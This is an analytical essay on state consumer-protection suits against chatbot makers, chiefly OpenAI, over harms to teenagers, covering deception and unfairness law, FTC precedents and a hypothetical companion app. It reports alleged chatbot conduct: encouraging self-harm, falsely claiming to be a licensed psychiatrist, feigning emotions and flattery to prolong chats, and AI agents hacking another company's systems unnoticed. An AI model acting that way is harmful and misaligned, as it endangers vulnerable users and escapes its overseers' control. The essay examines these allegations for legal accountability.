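In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If that is true, the company had information about the danger to one particular boy, though it could still say that no employee saw the flags. An investigator should therefore ask who received the flags, what the software did next, and whether managers ever considered making it interrupt such conversations. If managers decided to let the chatbot continue, that decision would be evidence of what they knew.

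Complaints can also prove that a company received a warning. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's system for European users. The sample is tiny and the system is European, so a US state would need the company's records of complaints from that state's residents.

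Private lawsuits can make internal documents public. The Florida Attorney General quotes private writings by OpenAI executives about making a profit, citing press coverage of the trial between Elon Musk and the company. The quotations may help show a motive, but they are not about children. Families' suits are more likely to produce safety records. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

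A state should also ask for the results of product experiments. Software companies often give two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. For example, the company behind a companion app might find that ending late-night chats calmed distressed teenagers but reduced the time they spent on the app, and its managers might then drop the idea. The experiment would be evidence that the late-night chats contributed to the teenagers' distress, and the managers' emails would be evidence that they knew this.

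### Injury and its cause

Researchers know much more about how many young people use chatbots as companions than about how this affects them. Common Sense Media's polling found that 72% of US teens had used an AI companion. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that term could include ChatGPT in this poll. About a third of the teens who had used an AI companion had done so for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support and romance. Neither figure shows whether the chatbots helped or harmed them.

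A survey that found more loneliness among teenagers who befriend chatbots would not show that the chatbots caused it. A company's lawyer would point out that lonely people have more reason to befriend a chatbot. Something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The result would even be consistent with chatbots comforting people who were already lonely.

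Researchers could get better evidence by following the same children over time, or by randomly assigning some of them to use a chatbot less. They could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide, so for the most serious injuries a state will have to rely on individual records and clinical judgment.

The companies' own statistics need the same scrutiny. OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped using ChatGPT, or ended the chat, within five minutes, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway. OpenAI also reported that less than 2% of teens interact with ChatGPT for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That could still be a lot of teenagers, because the total group is very large.

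Clinicians can explain why a particular reply is dangerous. Radesky told Fowler that teens are especially sensitive to chatbots that talk as if they have feelings, because belonging and feeling understood are "powerfully rewarding" at that age. This is a plausible account of how dependence might develop, but it does not measure how often dependence occurs.

When a child has died, the company will often argue that the child was already in crisis. OpenAI said in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This could be a strong defence in a wrongful death case, which depends on what caused the death, but a jury might still decide that a chatbot made an existing crisis worse.

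A state can avoid much of that dispute because it doesn't have to establish why one child died. The FTC Act's definition of unfairness covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, and a deception claim does not require proof that anyone was hurt. The state can instead show that many children in distress use the product and that the product regularly gives them dangerous answers. The company's argument may even help the state here, because if users often arrive in crisis, the company had good reason to prepare for them.

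The state would still have to prove that injury was likely. A few shocking answers to prompts designed to produce them might not persuade a judge, so the records of real conversations are very valuable.

### The invented companion app

The state already has some of the evidence it needs against the invented app.

| What the state wants to prove | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Children used the app | 60,000 users under 18, including 5,000 under 13 | Evidence that the company knew their ages |
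| The chatbot gave harmful replies | 200 chats flagged for self-harm | The replies, and tests of the current version |
| Injury followed or was likely | Nothing beyond the flags | Clinicians' review of the chats, and any complaints from families |
| The company knew | Flags raised by the company's own filters | Who saw the flags, when, and what they did |

If a real app had no age check, the company would probably dispute the user numbers, and the state would have to estimate users' ages from surveys, school-related conversations and other signs.

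The attorney general should first order the company to preserve its records, because it may delete old chats or replace the model. Investigators should then get the 200 flagged chats in full, under rules that protect the users' privacy, and find out which ones came from minors.

Suppose clinicians find that 120 of the chats are song lyrics, jokes or other false alarms. The other 80 are all from minors who seem to be in real distress, and in 30 of those chats the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The state would then have good evidence of likely injury, even if it didn't know of any child who had been injured.

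The dates matter too. If managers read the 30 dangerous chats in March and approved the "safe for teens" advertisement in April, they could hardly say they believed the advertisement was true.

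## Claiming deception about safety

Deception is usually the simplest claim to bring against a chatbot company. The state only has to show that the company was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them.

### The deception test

The FTC set out its test in a policy statement that it sent to Congress in October 1983. A case needs three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead
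- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances
- materiality, which means that the point is likely to affect what the consumer does about the product

Courts in many states follow the FTC's approach when they interpret their own statutes, although the wording of those statutes varies.

The FTC considers the overall impression a company creates, so a false headline may still be deceptive even if small print corrects it. A factual claim also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers without checking can therefore break the law even if nobody has proved that the chatbot is dangerous.

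Consumers can reasonably understand the same words in different ways, and a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of them. Materiality is rarely hard to show in a child safety case because the FTC presumes that claims about health and safety matter to consumers.

When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The agency has long recognised that children are worse than adults at spotting exaggeration, so a claim that a reasonable parent would recognise as an advertiser's boast could still deceive a child. For example, a reasonable 12-year-old may believe a chatbot's claim that it misses her.

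A parent reads the app-store page and decides whether to allow the app, while the child reads the chat and decides whether to confide in the chatbot or follow its advice. A state should specify which audience each statement misled, or the company may answer a claim about children with evidence of what their parents understood.

### The suits against OpenAI

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 each claim that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that it created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). Most of the statutes they rely on are general, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, as Carolino (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska,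 West Virginia*.

The states say that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. In fact, they allege, ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The suits also cover AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Those incidents may help show that OpenAI exaggerated its testing, but they have little to do with what it told parents.

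Iowa also alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings or restrict minors' use. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), Iowa's petition cites suits by parents, some of whom say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe and that he died as a result. The claims in those suits are also unproven, so Iowa will need the chats themselves as evidence.

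Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told reporters that he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. They would be well placed to judge how a reasonable parent would understand OpenAI's assurances.

Texas sued OpenAI in Collin County on 23 October and, like Florida in June, named Sam Altman as a defendant. It brought one count under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and another under a state law on children's online safety. Texas alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

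Texas may have overstated part of its case. Bot Mutiny reported the state's claim that nothing checks the ages of people who use ChatGPT for free. But OpenAI does estimate users' ages, although the estimates can miss children.

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose own AI product competes with ChatGPT. That might make people doubt Paxton's motives, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements were true.

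Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November in Multnomah County Circuit Court, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. OPB reports that Oregon calls the current teen version's safeguards easy to bypass. The state also says that parents received no alert when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or mental health.

This may make Oregon's case more up to date than some of the others. Fortune noted that the allegations in the eight October suits might all concern events before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

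Oregon's claim also fits a practice listed in its statute, representing that a service has qualities or benefits it lacks. OpenAI can hardly claim it didn't know the statute applied to AI, because Rosenblum (2024), then the state's attorney general, had warned businesses that it did in *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company*.

OpenAI replies that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. After Texas sued, a spokesperson called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry - not just one company" (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). This may be a good argument for legislation, but it's a poor defence to a deception claim, because a false statement is still false even if competitors' products are worse.

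In early December 2026, all ten suits were still at an early stage and the states' claims remained allegations.

### Which safety claims a state can disprove

The company will probably argue that "safe for teens" is puffery, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that no reasonable person would rely on, such as calling an app "the friendliest in the world". A safety claim is harder to dismiss as puffery, because parents do rely on it when deciding what to let their children use.

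OpenAI is right that no system is perfect, and a reasonable parent wouldn't expect a chatbot to never make a mistake. But many parents would take "safe for teens" to mean that the company had checked how the chatbot treats teenagers, and that the chatbot doesn't regularly help them hurt themselves. The state can test this by showing the advertisement to a sample of parents and asking what they think it means.

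The state also needs the company's exact words. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that OpenAI keeps assuring parents directly that ChatGPT is safe. That general claim is enough for an interview, but in court Oregon will have to identify particular pages, posts or advertisements and show that they gave parents that message.

**General assurances.** Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's parental controls page, which uses the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). A judge could well call that phrase vague praise, because it describes the designers' attitude, which nobody can measure. OpenAI's statement that keeping communities safe is a "top priority" has the same problem.

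Such phrases may still contribute to a misleading overall impression, especially next to a list of protections that don't work. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it. If managers had repeatedly rejected safety fixes because they wanted to keep users chatting, a state could argue that they never believed safety was a top priority.

**Age ratings.** Developers generally get an app-store rating by answering the store's questions about the app's content. A state can compare those answers with the company's records, though the company may say that Apple or Google chose the rating. If the company told the store that its chatbot produced no sexual content while its own filters were flagging sexual chats every day, the state would have strong evidence of a false statement.

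Indiana brought a claim of this kind against TikTok in 2022, alleging that the app's 12+ rating misled parents about how much mature content children would see. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a state appeals court revived it in 2024.

Ratings are less useful against emotional manipulation. A company could answer every question about sex, violence and drugs truthfully and still sell a chatbot that makes children dependent on it.

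**Parental controls.** Claims about parental controls are often the easiest to test. If a company promises to alert parents within an hour when their child discusses suicide, investigators can link a parent's account to a child's test account, send messages about suicide from the test account, and check whether the alert arrives in time.

Whether a deception claim succeeds depends on what the company promised. If it said only that it *may* notify a parent when it detects serious distress, one missed alert might not prove deception. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its teen safeguards are designed to "reduce exposure" to harmful material, as Levy reported. Even a small reduction would make that statement true. Oregon will have to show that OpenAI promised or implied more than that to parents.

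Parental permission raises a similar difficulty. Oregon objects that OpenAI often fails to confirm a parent's permission, but OpenAI could reply that it was stating a rule for users and never promised to check. The state would answer that many parents would assume their child could not open an account without their permission.

A claim that a product was "adequately tested" is harder to disprove than a more specific one, because adequacy is partly a matter of judgment and a company can usually find an expert who thinks its testing was adequate. If a company instead says that child psychologists tested every new model before release, the FTC can check the company's records to see whether they did. Similarly, the FTC's case against Workado was strong because the agency could compare the advertised accuracy figure with independent test results.

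California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state can use events to challenge a company's claim about its testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Yet its AI agents allegedly attacked another company's systems for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when that company told it. The case is about hacking, but a state could use the same method against a false assurance about child safety testing.

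**Silence about known risks.** Arkansas alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's safety risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). An omission is easiest to challenge when it turns something the company said into a half-truth. If a company advertises a crisis-support feature but doesn't mention that it often fails in long conversations, parents will get a false impression of how well it protects their children.

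Complete silence is harder to treat as deception under Section 5. In 1984, the FTC decided that the tractor maker International Harvester had not deceived farmers by staying silent about a fuel hazard, although it had treated them unfairly. Silence is easier to challenge under some state laws, such as those of Iowa and Arizona, which expressly cover the omission of an important fact if the company intends people to rely on the omission.

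OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it has not been completely silent about the risks. Iowa's attorney general criticised the company by quoting Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, but OpenAI could cite the same remark as evidence that it publicly acknowledged the risks. The states might answer that few parents read technical posts or interviews with Altman before they let a child use ChatGPT.

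### When the chatbot makes the false statement

A chatbot can also mislead a child in conversation. Texas alleges that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to gain users' trust and keep them engaged.

In these cases the state has to show that the company is responsible for what the chatbot said. It can argue that the company trained the chatbot, chose how it speaks and profited when children believed it. The argument is stronger if the company knew about the false statements and allowed them to continue. It is weaker if a user wrote the character's instructions, because the company will blame the user and may also invoke Section 230.

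A child's age matters a great deal here. Most adults know that ChatGPT is a computer program and would not take "I missed you" literally, but a nine-year-old might. Even a 15-year-old who knows that a companion chatbot is software may believe that it cares about him.

A disclaimer helps the company only if children notice and believe it. Suppose a banner labels a character as fictional, but when a girl asks whether that is true, the character insists that it is a real therapist. The company would have to explain why she should have believed the banner.

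False claims about qualifications are among the clearest examples of deception. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which promoted its software as a "robot lawyer" comparable to a human professional. That claim was easy to attribute to the company because it appeared in the company's own marketing. But when a Character.AI character claims to be a doctor in a private conversation, the company may say that it never made the claim.

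In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licences, and the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act rather than its consumer protection statute. They allege that a chatbot character told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and supplied an invalid licence number. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, not the attorney general, brought the suit.

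An advantage of the licensing claim is that the state can focus on whether the chatbot presented itself as a doctor, without showing what a reasonable consumer would have believed. But the licensing law covers only medical practice, so it doesn't help when a chatbot claims to be a 16-year-old girl or a child's only true friend. The company can also argue that a fictional character does not practise medicine.

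Bad advice is harder to challenge as deception. If a chatbot tells a teenager that a dangerous mixture of drugs is safe, the answer is false. But the company may have warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes, and no company can promise that every answer will be right. Texas tries to address this by alleging that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". To win on this theory, Texas will need to identify what OpenAI said about reliability and show that errors were common or serious enough to make those statements misleading.

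### The FTC's statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026, the FTC announced a proposed policy statement on "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems". The agency reasons that companies market their chatbots as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible. A developer that secretly "steers" its chatbot toward some other goal would therefore be likely to deceive them. The developer could avoid this by clearly disclosing the goal, according to Keith Fentonmiller's opinion article *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026).

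The theory could either harm or help child safety. It might make a company reluctant to have its chatbot withhold accurate information, such as the lethal dose of a medicine, from a suicidal teenager. The company could address this by telling users that the chatbot sometimes puts safety ahead of a complete answer. But a state could also apply the theory to a chatbot that flatters children to keep them talking. Few parents would expect a "helpful" homework tool to have that goal, and companies are unlikely to advertise it.

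Fentonmiller argues that the First Amendment protects what the FTC calls steering because it is editing. He also says that the agency identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required it to evaluate the news coverage itself.

This is a serious objection to the proposed statement, since an official would often have to decide which answer to a disputed question was accurate. It's much less persuasive against an ordinary safety claim, because a court can decide whether a company sent parents the alerts it promised without judging anyone's opinions.

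The statement was still a proposal when Fentonmiller wrote on 23 July. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will only explain how the agency interprets Section 5, and courts will be free to disagree.

### Harmful products with honest advertising

A company can often escape a deception claim by changing what it says without changing its product. Suppose it deletes "safe for teens" from its website and adds a prominent warning that its chatbot may encourage self-harm. The state could still seek penalties for the old advertisement, but it would have little basis for challenging the new wording, and children could go on using the same chatbot.

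An honest warning may lead a parent to refuse to allow the app, but it does nothing for a child whose parents never see it. A lonely teenager may also read the warning and keep using the chatbot, especially if he already trusts it.

Deception law can reward companies for saying less about safety. A company that publishes detailed promises about age checks, crisis alerts and testing gives investigators many more statements to disprove than a careless competitor that promises nothing. Enforcers can reduce this problem by focusing on important false claims instead of punishing every small error in a safety report.

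The limit also affects what a state can get a court to order. If a company's only violation was a false advertisement, a judge may order it to correct the advertisement but hesitate to ban minors from the product. Texas is seeking such a ban for ChatGPT. A state that wants the chatbot to change will usually also need to prove that the product is unfair.

### The invented app's advertisement

The attorney general has a good deception claim against the invented app. The company advertised it as "safe for teens", but clinicians found 80 flagged chats in which a minor seemed to be in real distress, and the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 30 of them.

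The company will probably point out that it has 60,000 users under 18, so those 30 chats involved at most one in 2,000 of them. The state should reply that most children never tell the app that they want to hurt themselves, so the other users' chats show little about how it responds to those who do. Among the 80 children whose distress the filters caught, the chatbot encouraged self-harm in more than a third of cases, which few parents would call safe.

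The attorney general should ask parents in a survey what they understood by "safe for teens", and demand any tests the company ran before using the phrase. If it ran none, the state could argue that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim. If managers approved the advertisement in April after reading the 30 chats, that would also help the state prove a willful violation where penalties depend on one.

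The 12+ rating is less useful because the state would need the company's answers to the app store's questions. A false answer about self-harm content could support a second claim. The missing age check doesn't by itself make the advertisement deceptive, because the company never said it checked ages.

Suppose the company replaces the advertisement with "for entertainment only" in June, after receiving the state's demand for documents. The state can still pursue the company for what it told parents in April and May. But unless the new wording is also misleading, the deception claim will give the state little power over what the chatbot tells a distressed child in July.

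## Claiming that a design is unfair

A company can't escape an unfairness claim by deleting an advertisement, because the claim is about what the product does to people. But the state has to prove more than it would in a deception case, and many of the precedents involve financial harm rather than harm from conversations.

### The federal test

The FTC Act has defined unfairness since 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC has to show three things:

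- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

The agency may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. A commissioner who thinks it is wrong for a chatbot to tell a 12-year-old that it loves her still has to identify an injury.

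Congress based this test on a policy statement that the FTC sent to senators in December 1980. Lawyers still use the statement to interpret the test.

### When emotional harm counts

Under the FTC's 1980 statement, the injury is usually financial, but unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. The FTC gave the example of Philip Morris, which gave out free razor blades in a way that let small children get them, and which settled in 1973. A chatbot that tells a distressed 13-year-old how to cut herself creates a similar danger.

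A grave injury can be substantial even if it is rare. In the International Harvester case, the FTC found the injury substantial even though it knew of only about a dozen serious accidents, one of them fatal, among some 1.3 million tractors. The FTC may likewise reject a chatbot company's defense that only a tiny percentage of its chats go wrong.

Emotional harm is a harder basis for an unfairness claim. Under the 1980 statement, emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", as when an advertisement offends some viewers. A footnote leaves room for an exception in extreme cases where someone can clearly demonstrate tangible injury. An enforcer who alleges only that teenagers become attached to a companion chatbot will therefore probably fail. The claim has a better chance if the attachment led to tangible harm, such as lost sleep, failed classes, therapy costs or self-injury.

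The Florida Attorney General tries to make this connection in the state's suit against OpenAI. The complaint cites a Drexel University study of teenagers' online posts about their chatbot use, some of which described disrupted sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. The teenagers were already writing about their own overuse, so their posts can't show how common the problem is.

Florida also cites a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

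### What a child or parent can avoid

Consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and a practical way to prevent it. A distressed child may have neither, because she doesn't know that the chatbot's tone might shift after two hours, and the conversation itself may weaken her wish to leave.

The company will usually argue that the child's parents could have protected her by refusing permission, turning on parental controls or looking at her phone. Section 45(n) refers to what "consumers themselves" can avoid, but leaves open whether a parent's chance to prevent the harm counts against a child who had no chance to avoid it.

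Whether parents had a realistic opportunity to prevent the harm depends on the product. A parent who sets up a talking toy knows it exists, but a teenager can open a free chatbot in a browser without anyone else knowing. Florida points out that OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. Without a link, the parent gets no alerts, and Florida alleges that even linked parents get them only in "limited situations".

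Florida's main argument on this point is weaker. It alleges that people cannot avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. OpenAI could reply that the complaint itself cites dozens of news stories about those dangers. OpenAI could also add a warning to ChatGPT, which would weaken the argument without making the chatbot safer. Florida would do better to focus on children whose parents would never see such a warning.

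### Weighing the benefits to other users

Chatbots help many people, including children. If a court weighs one teenager's injury against all the benefits ChatGPT provides to its users, OpenAI has a good chance of winning.

The state should therefore choose carefully which practice to challenge. Offering a chatbot to minors has large benefits, but continuing a romantic role-play after a user says she is 13 has hardly any, and a company could end such role-plays without taking homework help away from anyone.

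Other changes have greater drawbacks. An age check can require adults to submit identity documents or face scans, and some will stop using the product instead. A chatbot that ends every sad conversation would cut off children who only wanted to talk. Expensive safeguards could also drive small developers out of the market, which matters because the statute counts benefits to competition.

Longer conversations increase the company's revenue, but this counts as a benefit only to the extent that consumers share in it, perhaps through a free service. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's agreeable manner keeps people talking, which gives OpenAI more training data and leads some users to buy subscriptions. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio is weak evidence on its own, because yes is the right answer to many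 questions.

OpenAI's own record is more useful to the state. The company admitted in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made its responses "overly supportive but disingenuous", and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that excessive flattery is an unavoidable drawback of chatbots.

### Children's purchases on phones and tablets

The FTC used the unfairness test to protect families in three cases about in-app purchases. In each case, children had run up charges on their parents' accounts while playing games, many of which were free.

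Apple settled with the FTC in January 2014 and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents that typing a password to approve one purchase opened a 15-minute window in which their child could buy more without asking. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that the complaints came from a tiny share of customers and that most people benefited from not having to retype a password. A chatbot company could make a similar argument.

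Google settled a similar case that September. Amazon fought its case, and in April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for the FTC without a trial. The judge counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as part of the injury, and didn't accept that parents should have expected charges in apps labelled free.

These cases help an enforcer because the FTC did not need to prove that Apple, Google or Amazon had lied. It could challenge the design of the purchasing process and treat a parent as the victim of something a child did. But the injury was an unauthorised charge on a credit card bill, and none of the cases shows that a court would accept dependence or despair as substantial injury. Only Amazon's case produced a ruling, which courts elsewhere don't have to follow.

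### Chat with strangers on by default

The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, is a closer parallel to a case about chatbots. Epic matched children and teenagers with strangers and left live voice and text chat on by default. The FTC alleged that players bullied, threatened and harassed children, and exposed them to traumatising subjects such as suicide. Epic's employees had urged the company to change the default. Epic eventually added a switch to turn off voice chat, but players had trouble finding it.

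In December 2022, Epic agreed to turn chat off by default for children and teenagers. The settlement also resolved claims under COPPA, but the unfairness claim covered teenagers, whom COPPA does not protect.

An enforcer could cite the Epic case to argue that a default setting can be unfair because of what it lets children see and hear. Causation might be simpler with a chatbot, since the harmful words come from the company's own software rather than from another player. But Epic settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right. The FTC also did not ask Epic to control what anyone said, and changing a chatbot's replies raises free speech questions that turning off a microphone does not.

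The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney went further in 2024, when they accused NGL Labs of unfairly marketing an anonymous messaging app to young people despite knowing about bullying on it. NGL agreed to keep under-18s off the app. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, supported the case but wrote that the law does not always forbid marketing anonymous messaging apps to teenagers. He would presumably want similar proof about a particular chatbot before agreeing to keep teenagers off it.

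### Why the FTC has not written a general rule

Suing companies one at a time is slow. A rule for all chatbots might be better, but Congress punished the FTC when it once tried to write a broad rule for children.

In 1978 the agency's staff proposed three restrictions on television advertising. The first would have banned all advertising to audiences with many children too young to understand that an advertisement is meant to sell them something. The second would have banned advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to harm their teeth. The third would have required companies that advertised other sugary foods to those older children to pay for health messages. The food, toy, advertising and broadcasting industries fought the proposal, and a Washington Post editorial accused the FTC of trying to become a "national nanny".

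Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and then passed a law limiting its powers. The FTC abandoned the proposal in 1981. One restriction from the 1980 law, 15 U.S.C. 57a(h), still prevents the FTC from issuing a rule in the 1978 children's advertising proceeding, or in any "substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that the advertising is unfair.

That bar covers only rules that treat advertising to children as unfair. It doesn't stop the FTC from suing a single company over an unfair advertisement aimed at children, or from making rules against deceptive advertising or about how companion chatbots respond to a child who mentions suicide. The difficult case would be a chatbot that urges an eight-year-old to buy a virtual gift in the middle of a conversation, because a company could call that advertising.

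The bigger obstacle is the procedure. To write a general rule against unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC has to:

- publish an advance notice and invite comments
- show that the practice is widespread
- publish a proposed rule and, if the rule is likely to have large economic effects, a preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits
- offer an informal hearing, with cross-examination on some disputed facts
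- publish a final rule that can survive a challenge in court

A court can strike down the rule if the FTC makes a mistake at any stage. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency had skipped the preliminary analysis. The FTC had started work on the rule in 2019. If a chatbot rule took six years, a child who is now 12 would be 18 by the time it took effect.

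### Snap's My AI

In January 2025, the FTC came close to suing Snap over My AI, a chatbot the company had added to Snapchat in 2023. Snap put My AI at the top of users' chat lists and at first let only paying subscribers remove it, much like Epic's decision to leave voice chat on.

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the FTC announced that it was referring a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC cited alleged risks and harms to young users but did not publish the complaint, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it alleged unfairness, deception or both.

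The commission's three Democrats approved the referral. Ferguson, who became chairman days later, did not vote but published a dissent arguing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment.

The Justice Department had not announced a suit by 30 June 2025, when Utah filed its own. Utah alleged that the My AI chatbot had advised an account for a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and had told an account for a 13-year-old how to set the mood for sex with a 31-year-old. The suit also covered other Snapchat features, including "streaks", which reward friends for messaging each other every day.

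Utah sued under its privacy statute and its Consumer Sales Practices Act, which bans deceptive and "unconscionable" practices, so it didn't have to satisfy the federal unfairness test or persuade Ferguson.

### Florida's broader claims

Before 1980 the FTC used a looser test for unfairness. The agency considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The FTC dropped the morality part, but courts in some states still use it, and those states can challenge conduct that the FTC can't.

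Florida pleads the old test and the modern one together. Its complaint against OpenAI has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act:

- unfair and immoral practices
- unconscionable practices
- deceptive practices
- unfair collection of young children's data, which borrows its standard from COPPA

The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

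Florida lists ten overlapping faults in its count on unfair and immoral practices. It alleges that OpenAI offers ChatGPT to children without adequate age checks or parental consent, makes tips on self-harm and eating disorders readily available, and includes features that promote compulsive use. Florida says these features include ChatGPT's use of the first person, imitation of emotion, suggestions for continuing the conversation, and default memory of personal details from earlier chats.

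Some of these features are better targets than others. Many adults like a chatbot that remembers their allergies or their job, and a court may doubt that a chatbot's use of the word "I" injures anyone. The case for limiting features that prolong a conversation is stronger, at least when the user is a child in distress.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. The state claims that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, a judge might well call the conduct unscrupulous even without precise evidence of how many people were hurt.

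OpenAI can argue that the court should apply the federal test anyway, because Florida's statute requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. OpenAI might also cite the statute's exclusion of claims for personal injury or death. Florida could reply that it is enforcing the law for the public, not suing for an injured person, but its request for damages under the statute makes that reply less convincing.

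The unconscionability count has a different problem. Under the Florida precedent that the state quotes, a contract is unconscionable only if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other side. Children can't negotiate OpenAI's terms of use, but Florida's complaint about the substance of the deal is that ChatGPT lacks adequate safety features and that OpenAI misleads people about its safety. Neither is a contract term, so the state will need the court to interpret "unconscionable" more broadly.

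OpenAI may also raise defences it has used in other cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The first argument could defeat Florida's counts on defective design and failure to warn, which depend on ChatGPT being a product. It would do little to defeat the unfairness counts, because the state's consumer protection statute also covers services.

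An OpenAI spokesperson said that minors need significant protection and that the company has put industry-leading safeguards in place, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. Such safeguards could help OpenAI show under the federal test that families can avoid the harm, provided the safeguards work and parents know about them.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to COPPA. In July the state asked the federal court to return the case and make OpenAI pay its legal costs, arguing that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for the move, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge did return it in September after finding no federal jurisdiction. Other states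 can now be a little more confident that a state claim borrowing COPPA's standards will stay in state court.

### Florida's request for an injunction

On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants the court to:

- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
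- prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- stop it from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

A judge normally grants such an order only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that the court could not repair later, such as a child's death. But much of the motion concerns hacking by OpenAI's agents, which is weak evidence of immediate danger to teenagers in Florida.

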